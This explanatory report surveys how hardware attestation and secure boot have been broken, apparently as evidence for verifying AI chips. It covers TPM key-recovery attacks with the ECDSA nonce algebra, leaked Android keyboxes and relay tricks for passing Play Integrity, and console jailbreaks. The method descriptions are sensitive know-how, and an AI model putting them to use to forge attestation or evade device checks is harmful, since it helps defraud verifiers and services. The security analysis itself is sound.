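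ROCA was unusually easy for a verifier to handle. The pattern is visible in the public key, so a verifier can test for it and reject weak attestation keys. Svenda and colleagues also found that endorsement keys from affected TPM versions lacked the pattern, apparently because Infineon had generated them elsewhere, but they had only two such keys to examine. If other endorsement keys were also unaffected, an owner could update the TPM, generate a new attestation key and use the old endorsement key to prove that it came from genuine hardware.

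TPM-FAIL exploited the time a TPM takes to sign. In the common elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA, each signature uses a new secret number k. If h is the hash of the message, d the private key, n a fixed public number and r and s the two halves of the signature, then

s = k⁻¹(h + d·r) mod n

Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

Moghimi and colleagues noticed that some TPMs signed slightly faster when k began with zeros. One signing time reveals little, but they could recover d by combining many. They recovered the key from Intel's firmware TPM after about 1,300 signatures, in under two minutes, and from a separate STMicroelectronics chip after fewer than 40,000. They also recovered a server's key over a local network by timing 45,000 connections.

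Svenda and colleagues later found a worse flaw in some of the same Intel versions: the last 32 bits of k were always the same. Each signature therefore revealed about 32 bits of information about a 256-bit key, so nine signatures are enough to compute the key without timing anything. Later firmware does not have the flaw, but Intel never announced it. The update does not protect keys already in use, because anyone who kept nine old signatures from one key can still compute that key.

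faulTPM, published in April 2023, needs physical access but little money. Jacob and colleagues used fault injection on AMD processors to extract a secret unique to each chip, which decrypts everything its firmware TPM has stored. The equipment cost about $195, and after some practice they needed two to three hours for each new machine. Repeating the attack on the same machine took about 15 minutes. They had in mind a thief with a stolen laptop and called prolonged physical access a strong requirement, but an owner who wants to deceive a verifier meets it automatically.

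| | Tarnovsky (2010) | ROCA (2017) | TPM-FAIL (2019) | faulTPM (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bypass | Secrets read inside the chip | Private key computed from public key | Private key computed from signing times | All stored TPM data decrypted |
| Time to first public break | Nine years from the first TPM specification | At least five years; affected chips date from 2012 or earlier | About six years for Intel's firmware TPM | Under four years from the first affected processors |
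| Cost | Six months and a $70,000 microscope, then skilled work on each chip | Up to $40,300 per key | No special equipment; minutes per key on Intel | About $195, then two to three hours per machine |
| Reach | Infineon chips of the same design | RSA keys generated on affected Infineon chips | Certain Intel and STMicroelectronics TPMs | Firmware TPMs on AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors |
| Repair | No update can strengthen the physical shielding | Update and new keys; public eight months after the report to Infineon | Intel update after nine months; corrected STMicroelectronics version after four | None for processors already sold |
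| Visibility to the verifier | None from the signature | Weak keys are recognisable | None from the signature | None from the signature |

Reach in the table means the range of vulnerable products, not the number of people who used each method. The published accounts concentrate on harms other than forged attestation. TPM-FAIL broke into a private network connection, and faulTPM decrypted a BitLocker disk. But each method could also yield attestation keys, which an attacker could use to sign any register values. TPM-FAIL threatens only elliptic-curve keys, and ROCA only RSA keys. Eavesdropping on a separate TPM's wires is less useful for this, because it exposes the disk key but not the attestation key.

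Security certificates were a poor guide to which TPMs would fail. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, independent laboratories test products to a numbered assurance level. ROCA affected devices certified at level 5+, according to Qualys. The STMicroelectronics chip in TPM-FAIL had a level 4+ certificate, and the requirements for TPMs explicitly covered timing attacks. Intel's and AMD's firmware TPMs had no such certificates when Svenda and colleagues checked, and neither did Pluton.

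More recent findings concern the processor around the TPM. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 essay by an engineer who has worked on firmware security at Google, cites a key that was extracted in March and that protects Intel's trusted execution environment on one family of processors. But the essay is mainly about a problem that exists even if nobody breaks anything.

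### Too many legitimate measurements

A verifier needs to know which measurements to accept, and a large fleet of uncompromised PCs produces many. In the essay's example, three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three versions of the files that Linux loads first make 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations for one hardware model, and 360 for five models. Boot settings add more, and every update completely changes the value of at least one register.

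Even identical machines can have different register values, because the values depend on the order in which a PC starts its components, and that order may vary from one boot to the next. Intel calls such measurements "fragile". The essay quotes the Trusted Computing Group's own specification, according to which there may never be a "single 'known good' PCR value" for operating-system boot code.

Uncompromised machines also fail attestation because of faulty firmware. A TPM keeps parallel sets of registers for different hash functions. If the firmware's record of which sets are active doesn't match the TPM's, the computer starts normally, but attestation services reject it as compromised (raymo200915, 2025, *Measured Boot Pitfall PCR Bank Misconfiguration*). The developers of systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems, found that firmware on many machines doesn't record hardware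 details it is supposed to measure.

If very few machines have altered software, even a check with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a strict check wrongly rejects 1% of unaltered machines, and one machine in 10,000 has been altered. Out of a million machines, the check rejects about 10,000 unaltered ones and at most 100 altered ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false. No employer can investigate them all, and a company that wrongly cuts off 1% of its paying customers will soon relax the rules.

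Large verifiers have therefore stopped comparing whole registers. Intel, Google and Microsoft replay the log and apply rules to particular entries, such as requiring Secure Boot to be on. An ordinary update therefore no longer causes a rejection. But this works only if the verifier can interpret the entries. For firmware, the log often gives just a memory address and a size. Some manufacturers use undocumented formats, and Intel discloses parts of its method only under a confidentiality agreement. The hash also doesn't cover an entry's description, so an attacker can change it without causing a mismatch.

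Manufacturers could solve much of this by publishing signed lists of the measurements their firmware should produce. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets out a procedure for network equipment that requires suppliers to publish these lists. According to the essay, most manufacturers still don't, and there is no public database of good measurements. Each organisation has to build its own by measuring machines it believes to be clean.

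AI chips could avoid part of this problem, because much of it comes from the number of companies that contribute software to a PC. According to the essay, exact matching is practical where one party controls the entire software image, and a chip maker that writes all the firmware for its own product is in a similar position. Checking only the TPM's identity is easier still and requires no measurements, but it proves nothing about the software. That could be enough for a location ping, but not for an operating licence.

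## Checking the record: phones

Phones avoid much of the measurement problem that makes PCs hard to check. An Android phone's bootloader checks the operating system's signature and passes the result to protected hardware, which reports it in a few standard fields. A verifier therefore doesn't have to replay a log or keep a database of good hashes, but it must trust the bootloader's result and the key that signs the report, and many of those keys have leaked.

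### What an Android phone reports

Google added key attestation in Android 7.0, according to *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), and requires it on phones that launch with Android 8.0 or later. An app asks the phone to generate a key pair in its trusted execution environment, or in a separate security chip if the phone has one. The hardware uses its attestation key to sign a certificate for the new key. The app then sends its server the full certificate chain, which should end at Google's root key.

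The certificate describes the phone as well as the key. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) lists the bootloader's lock status, the boot state, the operating system's patch level and the app's identity among the certificate's contents. The boot state is "verified" if the phone started its manufacturer's operating system, "self-signed" if it started another system whose key the owner had installed, and "unverified" if the bootloader is unlocked and so will start any operating system. The hardware gets the app's identity from the operating system, so that part of the certificate is only as reliable as the operating system.

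A server can accept a forged attestation if it doesn't check which root a certificate chain leads to. Phones from before Android 7.0 produce certificates in the same format but sign them with a key from Android's public source code, which anyone can copy, so Google tells developers to check the root. *Breaking Chains* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports many vulnerabilities in how one implementation of key attestation handled keys and certificates.

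Few developers do this work themselves. *KeyDroid* (2025), a large study of how Android apps store keys, found that apps requested an attestation certificate for only 0.98% of their keys. Even that was a marked increase from January 2021, when a scan of 112,886 apps found five that used key attestation.

### From SafetyNet to Play Integrity

Developers more often have a Google service examine a phone's evidence than examine it themselves. The first such service was SafetyNet, which Google introduced in 2017, deprecated in June 2022 and shut down in January 2025 (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026, *AttestLens*). Google's software on the phone collected evidence, and Google's servers returned a signed result. The app's own server was supposed to create the nonce and verify the signature, but some developers did both on the phone, where a tampered app could skip both steps.

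Its replacement, Play Integrity, dates from February 2022. It splits the verifier's work between Google, which judges the phone, and the app's server, which decides how to respond. The service also reports whether the app is unmodified and came from Google Play. In "classic" mode, Google makes a fresh assessment for every request. The newer "standard" mode is faster because it reuses evidence stored on the phone, but that can lengthen the gap between the check and the action it is meant to protect. Neither mode closes the gap completely. According to *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026), Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent measure software only when it loads, not while it runs.

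Google grades phones at three levels. Its *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the definitions that have applied to phones with Android 13 or later since May 2025.

| Verdict | What the phone must have | What the verdict leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Physical Android hardware with key attestation | The owner may have modified the operating system, and the phone may be answering for another device |
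| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's operating system | The phone may have missed years of security updates |
| Strong | Everything for the device verdict, plus security updates from the last year | Flaws that those updates do not fix |

Before May 2025, Google already used hardware evidence on some phones. The change required it for all three verdicts on Android 13 or later, while older versions still rely partly on other signals. Google estimated that about 0.4% fewer checks would return the device verdict, and that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5% because of the new rule about recent updates. The hardware requirement therefore excluded very few phones. The update rule excluded many more, and the manufacturers of those phones may simply have stopped updating them.

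As an exception to the hardware condition, Google can issue a temporary verdict using other signals when hardware evidence is unavailable. This keeps honest customers connected when something goes wrong with their phones' keys, but a passing verdict is not always based on hardware evidence.

### Why one leaked key affects 100,000 phones

A phone with its own permanent attestation key would give every app the same unique identifier, making the owner easy to track. Google therefore had manufacturers install each key on at least 100,000 phones. It supplied these batch keys itself and required one on every device produced with Android 8.0 or later (Google, 2019).

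Anyone who copies such a key can produce genuine signatures that could have come from any of the 100,000 phones in the batch. Google can revoke the key, but then every honest phone in the batch also fails the check. If 500 tampered phones were using a stolen batch key, revoking it would stop them but would also make 200 honest phones fail for each tampered one.

Most leaks seem to have come from poor handling rather than broken cryptography. Manufacturers received the keys in files called keyboxes. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from a company that makes attestation-checking software, explains that manufacturers would normally encrypt each file so that only one phone's hardware could open it. Some manufacturers or suppliers instead used unencrypted files meant for testing. Google's certification rules forbid this on phones for sale, but Google cannot fully automate the check and relies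 partly on audits and the manufacturers' word.

Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes other routes: manufacturers published the means to decrypt a keybox in their own update files, and attackers extracted keys through flaws in the trusted execution environment. Guardsquare, which sells app protection, calls leaked keyboxes the most common way to bypass key attestation so far.

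### How long a stolen key keeps working

Google publishes the list of revoked keys, with a reason for many of the entries, but its documentation gives no total and no history of how the list has grown. A total would be hard to interpret, because one entry may affect a single phone or a batch of 100,000. A hundred revoked batch keys could cover ten million phones, nearly all of them owned by honest users. A total also would not show how many people had used each key before Google found it.

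There is more evidence on how long leaked keys last, but it is imprecise. Google says it typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering it. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that openly traded keys often last from a few days to a couple of weeks. Licel says in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) that it sees criminals using leaked keys an average of two months before Google revokes them. Licel sells banks early warning of these keys and has published no data to support the figure.

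These estimates are compatible because they start from different events. Google counts from discovery, the community reports describe keys that have already spread widely, and Licel counts from the first misuse it sees. If all of them are roughly right, most of the misuse of a leaked key happens before Google knows about the leak.

Heavy use shortens a key's life. Google looks for keys in attestation data and on social media, so a key shared by thousands of people will soon attract attention, while one used sparingly by a small group may not. Some sellers advertise "VIP" keys that supposedly work for months or years. A-SIT Plus doubts this and says many of the keys for sale are already revoked or soon will be. But a buyer with a private source and a reason to be discreet would leave little trace in these reports, and a smuggling network is more like that buyer than like a hobbyist.

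Google usually delays revoking a key if it can first give the affected phones new ones securely, and it also considers how many phones are affected. The more honest owners share a key, the stronger the reason to leave it working. An AI chip maker that shared keys between customers would face the same conflict.

A-SIT Plus and Licel disagree about who uses the stolen keys. A-SIT Plus thinks they suit people who modify their own phones and want banking or other apps to keep working. Large malware campaigns would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys, and ordinary phishing is cheaper. A-SIT Plus concludes that in most deployments the leaks have "surprisingly little security impact". Licel associates the keys with identity and payment fraud. This bypass is the best-known weakness in the system, but its cost and reach remain largely unknown because neither company gives a price or estimates the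 number of users.

### Hiding the key behind another phone

Google can revoke a key only after finding it, which has encouraged attackers to stop sharing keys. In January 2026 Guardsquare described tampered phones relaying their attestation requests to other phones, a version of Parno's cuckoo attack. Relaying lets one key serve many phones without being posted online.

A phone can falsely pass attestation without a stolen key. On some models, a flaw in the boot process lets an owner run altered software while the bootloader still reports that it is locked. The protected hardware then signs this false report with its own genuine key, and the verifier has no independent measurements to check it against.

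An app's server can look for indirect signs that a key is being misused. Guardsquare suggests comparing each key with the phone that seems to be using it, since a batch key from one manufacturer should not turn up on another manufacturer's phone. A sudden rise in a key's use is also suspicious. The server can then stop accepting the key without waiting for Google. This requires a lot of data about customers' phones, and it finds careless attackers more easily than careful ones.

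### Remote Key Provisioning

*Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) announced Remote Key Provisioning, Google's answer to leaked factory keys. With this system, no secret attestation key passes through the factory.

1. During manufacture, the phone's protected hardware generates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer sends the public key to Google, and the private key stays in the hardware.
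2. When the phone first goes online, it generates a supply of attestation keys and uses the permanent private key to sign a request for certificates.
3. Google's server checks the request against the public key from the factory and issues short-lived certificates.
4. The phone assigns a different attestation key to each app, and asks for more certificates as the old ones expire or run out.

This gives each phone its own keys without making them a lasting identifier. Two apps on the same phone see different keys, so they cannot use them to recognise it. Bires says Google also divided its servers so that the one that identifies a phone has no access to the attestation keys issued to that phone. This separation protects owners only if Google runs the system as described, and outsiders cannot observe whether it does.

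The certificates generally lasted up to two months in 2022, but Google had cut this to 14 days by August 2026. A stolen attestation key is now useful for two weeks at most, and Google can stop renewing certificates for one compromised phone without affecting any others. An attacker who extracted a phone's permanent private key could keep requesting certificates until Google noticed. However, that would require attacking the secure hardware and would expose only one phone, whereas a leaked keybox exposes 100,000.

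The change has taken longer than Google planned. Bires expected the new system to be optional in Android 12 and compulsory in Android 13. According to Google's current documentation, support was still optional under its policy for Android 15, though A-SIT Plus describes it as required from that version. Phones that launch with Android 16 can use only the new system.

In 2026 Google also replaced the root key for phones that use Remote Key Provisioning. These phones began receiving certificates under the new root in February and have used it exclusively since 10 April. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for administrators, warns that any verifier that missed the deadline now rejects most modern Android phones. Genuine phones with valid certificates fail because the verifier's operator did not update its server.

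Phones with factory keys cannot move to the new root, so verifiers that want to serve them must keep trusting the old one, whose current certificate is valid until March 2042. Stolen batch keys will therefore keep working wherever a verifier accepts them, unless Google has found and revoked them. A bank could refuse all factory keys, but it would lose honest customers with older phones. A-SIT Plus points out that many of these phones hold keys that nobody can practically copy, because their manufacturers encrypted the files properly.

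The new system does not stop every relay either. Guardsquare says that one known boot flaw affects several models that already use Remote Key Provisioning. An attacker can make such a phone report a locked bootloader and answer attestation requests for other phones. But its keys belong to that phone alone, so a verifier that sees them in use on several phones has good evidence of a relay, which a batch key shared by many phones could not provide.

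### How many apps check

Google says apps and games make more than 20 billion Play Integrity checks a day. This is strong evidence that a company can run attestation at enormous scale, but it does not show how many apps make these checks or what happens to a phone that fails one. No comparable figure exists for TPMs in PCs.

In April 2025, three months after SafetyNet's shutdown, MacDonald and Herwig downloaded 125,421 Android apps and searched their code for markers of either service. About 90% contained none.

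| Category | Apps | Share with neither service | Of the rest, share with only SafetyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (over a million downloads) | 69,312 | 86.7% | 30.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 75.8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 77.3% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 84.6% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 78.3% |

Only 321 of the banking apps, or 2.5%, contained Play Integrity code. About three times as many still referenced only SafetyNet, which no longer worked. A bank that refused service whenever a SafetyNet check failed would have locked out all its Android customers in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never relied on the result for anything important or were written to carry on without it, in which case an attacker would not need to forge one.

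The banks that did not use Play Integrity generally did not make up for it with other defences. About 52% of their apps contained code to detect a phone whose owner had taken full control of the operating system, compared with 86% of the apps that used Play Integrity.

An app may contain Play Integrity without its developer having chosen it. Among 7,323 apps that contained its library, only 341 had Play Integrity code solely in the developer's own part of the program. In most of the others, at least some of the code came from ready-made components, and more than half contained Google's Firebase Authentication, a sign-in service. Such components often use the check to protect their suppliers' servers, which helps the app only if the supplier's service controls something the app needs.

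Searching an app's code can show that it contains a request for a verdict, but not whether the request is ever sent, or whether the app's server blocks a failing phone, asks for another form of identification or only records the result. The sample also gives an abandoned app the same weight as one with a hundred million users, and more than half the government apps had not been updated for over two and a half years. Low adoption among apps is therefore consistent with billions of checks a day, because a few very popular apps and components could account for most of them.

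Google reports in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% lower unauthorised usage, on average, than other apps. This figure comes from comparing different apps, not from an experiment. MacDonald and Herwig found that developers who adopt Play Integrity also tend to use other protections, so some of the difference may come from those. Google doesn't say how it counts unauthorised use that nobody detects.

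### GrapheneOS and the power to approve

Play Integrity also rejects some phones that nobody has compromised. Even a fully updated phone running GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones, fails the device verdict because the verdict requires a certified manufacturer's operating system. GrapheneOS objects that apps requiring this verdict exclude its users even though it keeps and strengthens Android's security model. A phone with its original system can pass after years without a security update.

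GrapheneOS accepts attestation itself, but wants app developers to use Android's key attestation directly and accept the "self-signed" boot state when the certificate contains one of GrapheneOS's published keys. A server could then confirm that a phone is running genuine GrapheneOS and refuse unknown systems. The project argues that this is more secure than Play Integrity, which it says still passes some phones with faulty attestation hardware. It also recommends that servers pin (remember) the key of each customer's phone, so that a key stolen from another phone couldn't be used to impersonate that customer.

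GrapheneOS says developers exclude it only because it does not license Google's apps and services, so they are enforcing Google's business interests rather than security. Google says certification is required because a certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests and follows Android's security and permissions rules, and it cannot give assurances about a system it has not certified. Google also says Play Integrity does not block anyone by itself, since each developer decides how to treat a verdict.

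Google's better argument is that Play Integrity saves developers maintenance work. A developer who checks certificates directly must follow root changes and revocations, work around faulty phones and keep a list of acceptable operating systems. Developers who used Play Integrity did not have to do anything for the new root in 2026. *KeyDroid* found that only a tiny share of keys had an attestation certificate, which suggests that most developers do not want this work, whatever they think of GrapheneOS.

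GrapheneOS is nevertheless right that the hardware does not require its exclusion. Android's certificates can identify GrapheneOS software, and the rejection comes from a list that somebody chose. Because Google is a convenient verifier, it has a large say over which operating systems people can use for banking. Individual developers can ignore Google's verdict, but that does little for a customer whose bank has not heard of GrapheneOS.

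### iPhones and checkm8

Apple relies more on blocking unapproved software than on reporting it. An iPhone's Secure Boot starts from a Boot ROM that contains Apple's public key, and iOS then checks the signatures of apps. The phone does this without a remote verifier. CNAS was referring to these checks when it cited iPhones as a precedent for AI chips. Jailbreaking removes these restrictions.

Apple offers App Attest for remote checks. An app generates a key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the phone's main chip, and Apple certifies that the key is held there and identifies the genuine app that created it. *I-HITL* (2026), a design for obtaining a person's approval through a phone, finds that App Attest, unlike Android's system, does not report on the integrity of the operating system, so a service cannot use it to rule out a jailbreak.

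The most important public break came in September 2019, when a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, which exploits a flaw in the Boot ROM. It affected every iPhone from the 4S of 2011 to the 8 and X of 2017, hundreds of millions of phones. The first affected chips had been on sale for about eight years by then. The exploit was free and needed only a computer, a cable and the phone itself, so after axi0mX's initial research, breaking each additional phone cost almost nothing.

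Because the flaw was in the Boot ROM, Apple could not repair phones it had already sold. The chips it introduced in 2018 do not have the flaw. On the affected phones, the altered code disappears when the phone restarts, so the user has to repeat the procedure. Checkm8 also does not by itself extract keys from the Secure Enclave.

checkm8 is therefore a precedent mainly for operating licences, which depend on the chip's software, and Android's leaked keys are one for location verification, which depends on a secret key.

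Apple could not fix the affected iPhones with an update, but none of them can run a version of iOS later than 16, which Apple released in 2022. An app that requires a newer version therefore excludes all of them. Jailbreaks for later iPhones have to rely on software flaws, which Apple can fix once it learns of them. At the end of 2025, nobody had publicly released a full jailbreak for an iPhone with iOS 17 or later.

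That record is better evidence of what hobbyists can do than of what governments can do. Commercial spyware makers have repeatedly broken into fully updated iPhones using flaws they kept secret for as long as they could. A working method is worth a lot to such a company, and publishing it as a jailbreak would help Apple fix the flaw.

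## Checking the record: game consoles

A game console's maker controls almost everything about it. Sony, for example, chooses the PlayStation's processor, writes its operating system, approves its games and runs the servers for online play. For decades, Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft have tried to keep owners from running unapproved software, and owners have found ways around the protections. Consoles therefore provide an unusually long record of companies defending a consumer product's hardware, software and online service against its owners.

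The makers do this mainly to protect their income. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the firmware company 3mdeb's notes on a talk by Xbox security engineer Tony Chen, explains that companies sell consoles at a loss and earn the money back on games. Piracy cuts into that income, and so do people who buy a subsidised console to use as a cheap PC. In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021), security expert Bruce Schneier recalled a 1999 paper he wrote with Adam Shostack about a problem that smart cards share with consoles: a company hands people a device containing secrets it has to keep from them.

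### How a console resists its owner

Early consoles checked the cartridge or disc but not the program on it. *Breaking the console*, a history by Prado, an engineer who teaches embedded systems, describes how the Nintendo Entertainment System of 1985 checked for a matching chip in each cartridge and the first PlayStation checked for a mark that ordinary CD writers could not copy. Once a disc passed, the PlayStation ran whatever was on it. The original Xbox of 2001 was one of the first major home consoles to check the software itself.

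Modern consoles check every stage of startup with Secure Boot. The makers also encrypt the stages, and the processor holds the keys. Fuses, tiny links in the chip that burn out permanently, record which version of the system software the owner has installed, so nobody can go back to an older one with a known flaw. The Xbox 360 had 768 bits of these fuses.

Other protections apply while the console is running. The processor encrypts the code it writes to memory, so someone who taps the wires sees only scrambled data. A hypervisor, a small program with more privileges than the operating system, controls which code may run. This limits what an attacker can do after taking over a game or even the operating system.

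Each console also has its own secret key and a certificate from the maker, which identify it when it goes online. Mike Hearn, commenting in crtasm's technology forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, explains that an Xbox One proves to Microsoft's Xbox Live servers that it is a genuine device in a secure state. This is remote attestation, and Microsoft can ban a console that fails it.

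### How earlier consoles failed

The original Xbox's security lasted about six months. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology memo from May 2002, describes how Andrew Huang recovered the console's secret startup code and key from a connection between two chips. Microsoft had left the connection unencrypted and relied on its speed to prevent others from reading it. Commercial equipment for reading it cost more than $25,000, but Huang made a $33 circuit board and attached it to a type of programmable chip that sold for about $50. Every Xbox contained the same secret, so he had to extract it only once.

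Huang advised trusting none of the connections inside a console. The Xbox 360 of 2005 largely took this approach, encrypting code in memory and using a hypervisor. Hackers first showed their own code running on it in late 2006, in an attack that used the game King Kong. A later attack combined old software that the console still accepted with a debugging interface that Microsoft had left open briefly during startup. An update blocked that attack but could not stop the next one, which used fault injection.

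A processor needs a steady voltage and a regular clock signal. Disturbing either one for a tiny fraction of a second can make the processor skip an instruction or copy the wrong data. If it skips the instruction that rejects unapproved software, the software starts, even though the cryptography is sound and the code has no bugs. Makers of unlicensed Nintendo cartridges used a crude version of this attack in the 1980s, sending a voltage spike to disable the console's checking chip.

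In 2011, two hackers known as GliGli and Tiros used a precisely timed disturbance to make the Xbox 360 skip a hash comparison. The equipment they used was cheap. Because the weakness was in the hardware, Microsoft could fix it only in later models.

Sony's mistake with the PlayStation 3 was mathematical. The company signed software with ECDSA, the same scheme as in the TPM-FAIL attack, which needs a new secret number k for each signature. Sony used the same k every time. With the symbols from that case, two signatures on different files give

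s₁ = k⁻¹(h₁ + d·r) mod n and s₂ = k⁻¹(h₂ + d·r) mod n

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key d, leaving only one unknown:

k = (h₁ − h₂)(s₁ − s₂)⁻¹ mod n

Anyone who has k can calculate d. The research group fail0verflow revealed the mistake in December 2010, and George Hotz later published the key. Owners could then sign their own software as if they were Sony. Prado notes that Sony could not easily revoke the key because it was built into the console's root of trust.

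The Nintendo Switch's security failed because of an ordinary programming error in its processor's Boot ROM. Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed the flaw in April 2018. It let an owner with a cable and a piece of wire run any code before the first signature check, and Nintendo could fix it only by using a revised chip in new consoles. Hypebeast's *The Nintendo Switch Is Vulnerable to Hacks* reported that the flaw also affected most other devices with the same processor, the Tegra X1. Nvidia, now the leading supplier of AI chips, made that processor.

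### Time to the first public break

The table gives more than one date for a console if a small break came long before a serious one. The last column shows whether modified consoles could use the maker's online service.

| Console and launch | Time to public break | Kind | Repair in consoles already sold | Online service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox, 2001 | About six months | Shared startup key read from an internal connection | None for the startup code in the chip | Offline only at first; Xbox Live opened later |
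| Xbox 360, 2005 | About one year for an attack through a game; under six for fault injection | Software flaw; later, startup check skipped | Updates for the earlier attacks, none for fault injection | Some got online until Microsoft banned them |
| PlayStation 3, 2006 | About four years | Sony's signing key computed | Very difficult | Some got online until Sony banned them |
| PlayStation 4, 2013 | About two years | Software flaws after a normal startup | Updates | Modified consoles lose access |
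| Xbox One, 2013 | Over ten years for a partial software break; over 12 for the Boot ROM | Kernel flaw; later, fault injection | None for the Boot ROM of the 2013 model | No public evidence of access |
| Switch, 2017 | 11 days for a minor break; 13 months for the Boot ROM | Boot ROM flaw | None | Access possible, with the risk of a ban |
| PlayStation 5, 2020 | About one year for a demonstration; almost six for a jailbreak of most versions | Software flaws | Updates | Mainly offline use |
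| Xbox Series X and S, 2020 | Under four years for a partial software break | Kernel flaw | Updates | No public evidence of access |
| Switch 2, 2025 | One day for a minor break; 16 months for a jailbreak | Software flaws | Update after 19 days | No public evidence of access |

A hacker found an exploit for the Switch 2 one day after launch, but this is limited evidence that console security is weak because the exploit gave its discoverer very little. It ran with the limited permissions of an ordinary program and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*, displayed a checkerboard pattern.

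Breaks that no update can fully repair are a better guide to how long a hardware design lasts. Five of the nine consoles have had one: the original Xbox, the Xbox 360, the PlayStation 3, the Switch and the 2013 Xbox One. Counting each console only until any such break, the nine have been on the market for about 50 years in total. That is about one break for every ten years that a console is on the market.

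Newer consoles have had unrepairable breaks less often. The three consoles launched before 2013 had three in about ten console-years, and the six launched since then have had two in about 40. The rate for the newer consoles is therefore about 5% a year, but with only two events the 95% range is wide, from roughly 0.6% to 18%. At those rates, the chance of an unrepairable break within five years would be between 3% and 59%. The calculation also assumes a constant yearly risk and counts only published breaks.

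### The PlayStation 5 and the Switch 2

In November 2021, a year after the PlayStation 5's launch, fail0verflow and a Google security engineer, Andy Nguyen, each announced that they had broken into it but did not publish their methods. Later public attacks worked only on particular software versions. In September 2026 hackers released Relapse, a jailbreak that worked on almost every version except the newest, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). The jailbreak took less than a minute and could run copies of games released that month. Most consoles then on sale in shops had a vulnerable version.

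The reported leak of the PlayStation 5's Boot ROM keys is less serious than it sounds. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* calls the leak alleged and explains that the keys would help hackers decrypt and study the bootloader, but would not by themselves jailbreak a console. To make a console accept altered code as genuine, a hacker would need either a flaw in the check or Sony's signing key, the kind of key that leaked from the PlayStation 3. If the leak is real, Sony can change the keys only in new chips, and hackers can look for such flaws in every console already sold.

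The first public Switch 2 jailbreak, on 22 October 2026, was more limited than Relapse. Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, reported that it could modify games but not run copied ones. The altered code disappeared when the owner switched the console off. The jailbreak relied on a program from Nintendo's online shop. Nintendo appears to have removed that program from the shop within a day, and an update on 10 November fixed the flaw, according to Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*.

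Sammy Hajhamid created the jailbreak with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the same month, Sony paid $50,000 to a hacker who had used AI to find a flaw in the PlayStation 5's hypervisor, according to CriticalPixel's *Sony Pays $50,000 for PS5 Hypervisor Bug, Homebrew Fumes* (2026). If AI makes such flaws easier to find, the times in the table will overstate how long similar software would last today. Manufacturers can use the same tools before release and can repair most software flaws afterwards, so easier discovery may matter most for mistakes in a Boot ROM.

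### The Xbox One's defence against physical attack

After the Xbox 360's failure, Microsoft designed the Xbox One with fault injection in mind. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a summary of a conference talk, Chen (2019) said that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without this happening. The claim about the PlayStation 4 was already out of date, because fail0verflow had shown Linux running on one in December 2015 and owners could run copied games by 2018.

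Chen's team assumed the attacker owned the console and could connect equipment to every pin of every chip. They therefore trusted only the main processor. An owner could replace the disk, memory or flash storage with a device that imitated it, so the processor had to check everything it read from them. The processor's features were 28 nanometres across, which the team considered too small for an owner to alter economically.

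According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted breaking into a console to cost more than buying ten games, or about $600. It accepted that someone with a semiconductor laboratory's equipment might succeed, because a person who wanted free games would not spend thousands of dollars on an attack. This was a sensible limit for a $499 console, but it means Microsoft never promised protection against a well-funded organisation.

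A small security processor inside the main chip managed startup. It recorded a hash of each stage in registers similar to a TPM's and used fuses to block old versions. Each key was available only during the stage that needed it, so an attacker who took over a later stage could not get the keys used in earlier ones. The processor decrypted a game and then re-encrypted it with a different key before putting it in memory.

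Microsoft could replace most of this software if somebody broke it. According to the abstract for RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the console tied each version to changing keys, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. Microsoft could not replace the security processor's Boot ROM, which contained only about 19 kilobytes of code. Microsoft wrote that code from scratch, and Hearn says it has no bugs.

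### The break of March 2026

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented the first public break of this Boot ROM at the RE//verse conference in March 2026, more than 12 years after the console's launch. He disturbed the chip's power supply twice during startup, first to keep memory protection off and then to make the processor run his own code. This gave him control of everything that started afterwards, and no update can fix the weakness.

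The attack requires opening and modifying the console, and it works only on the original 2013 model. KitGuru reports that it does not affect the later Xbox One S and One X or the Xbox Series consoles. A commenter in crtasm's thread who had followed the presentation said Microsoft had not finished debugging one of its defences against fault injection when it made the first units, and switched it on in later ones. Gaasedelen therefore broke the least protected version of the design. The later versions may be much stronger, or researchers may have had less time to adapt the attack to them.

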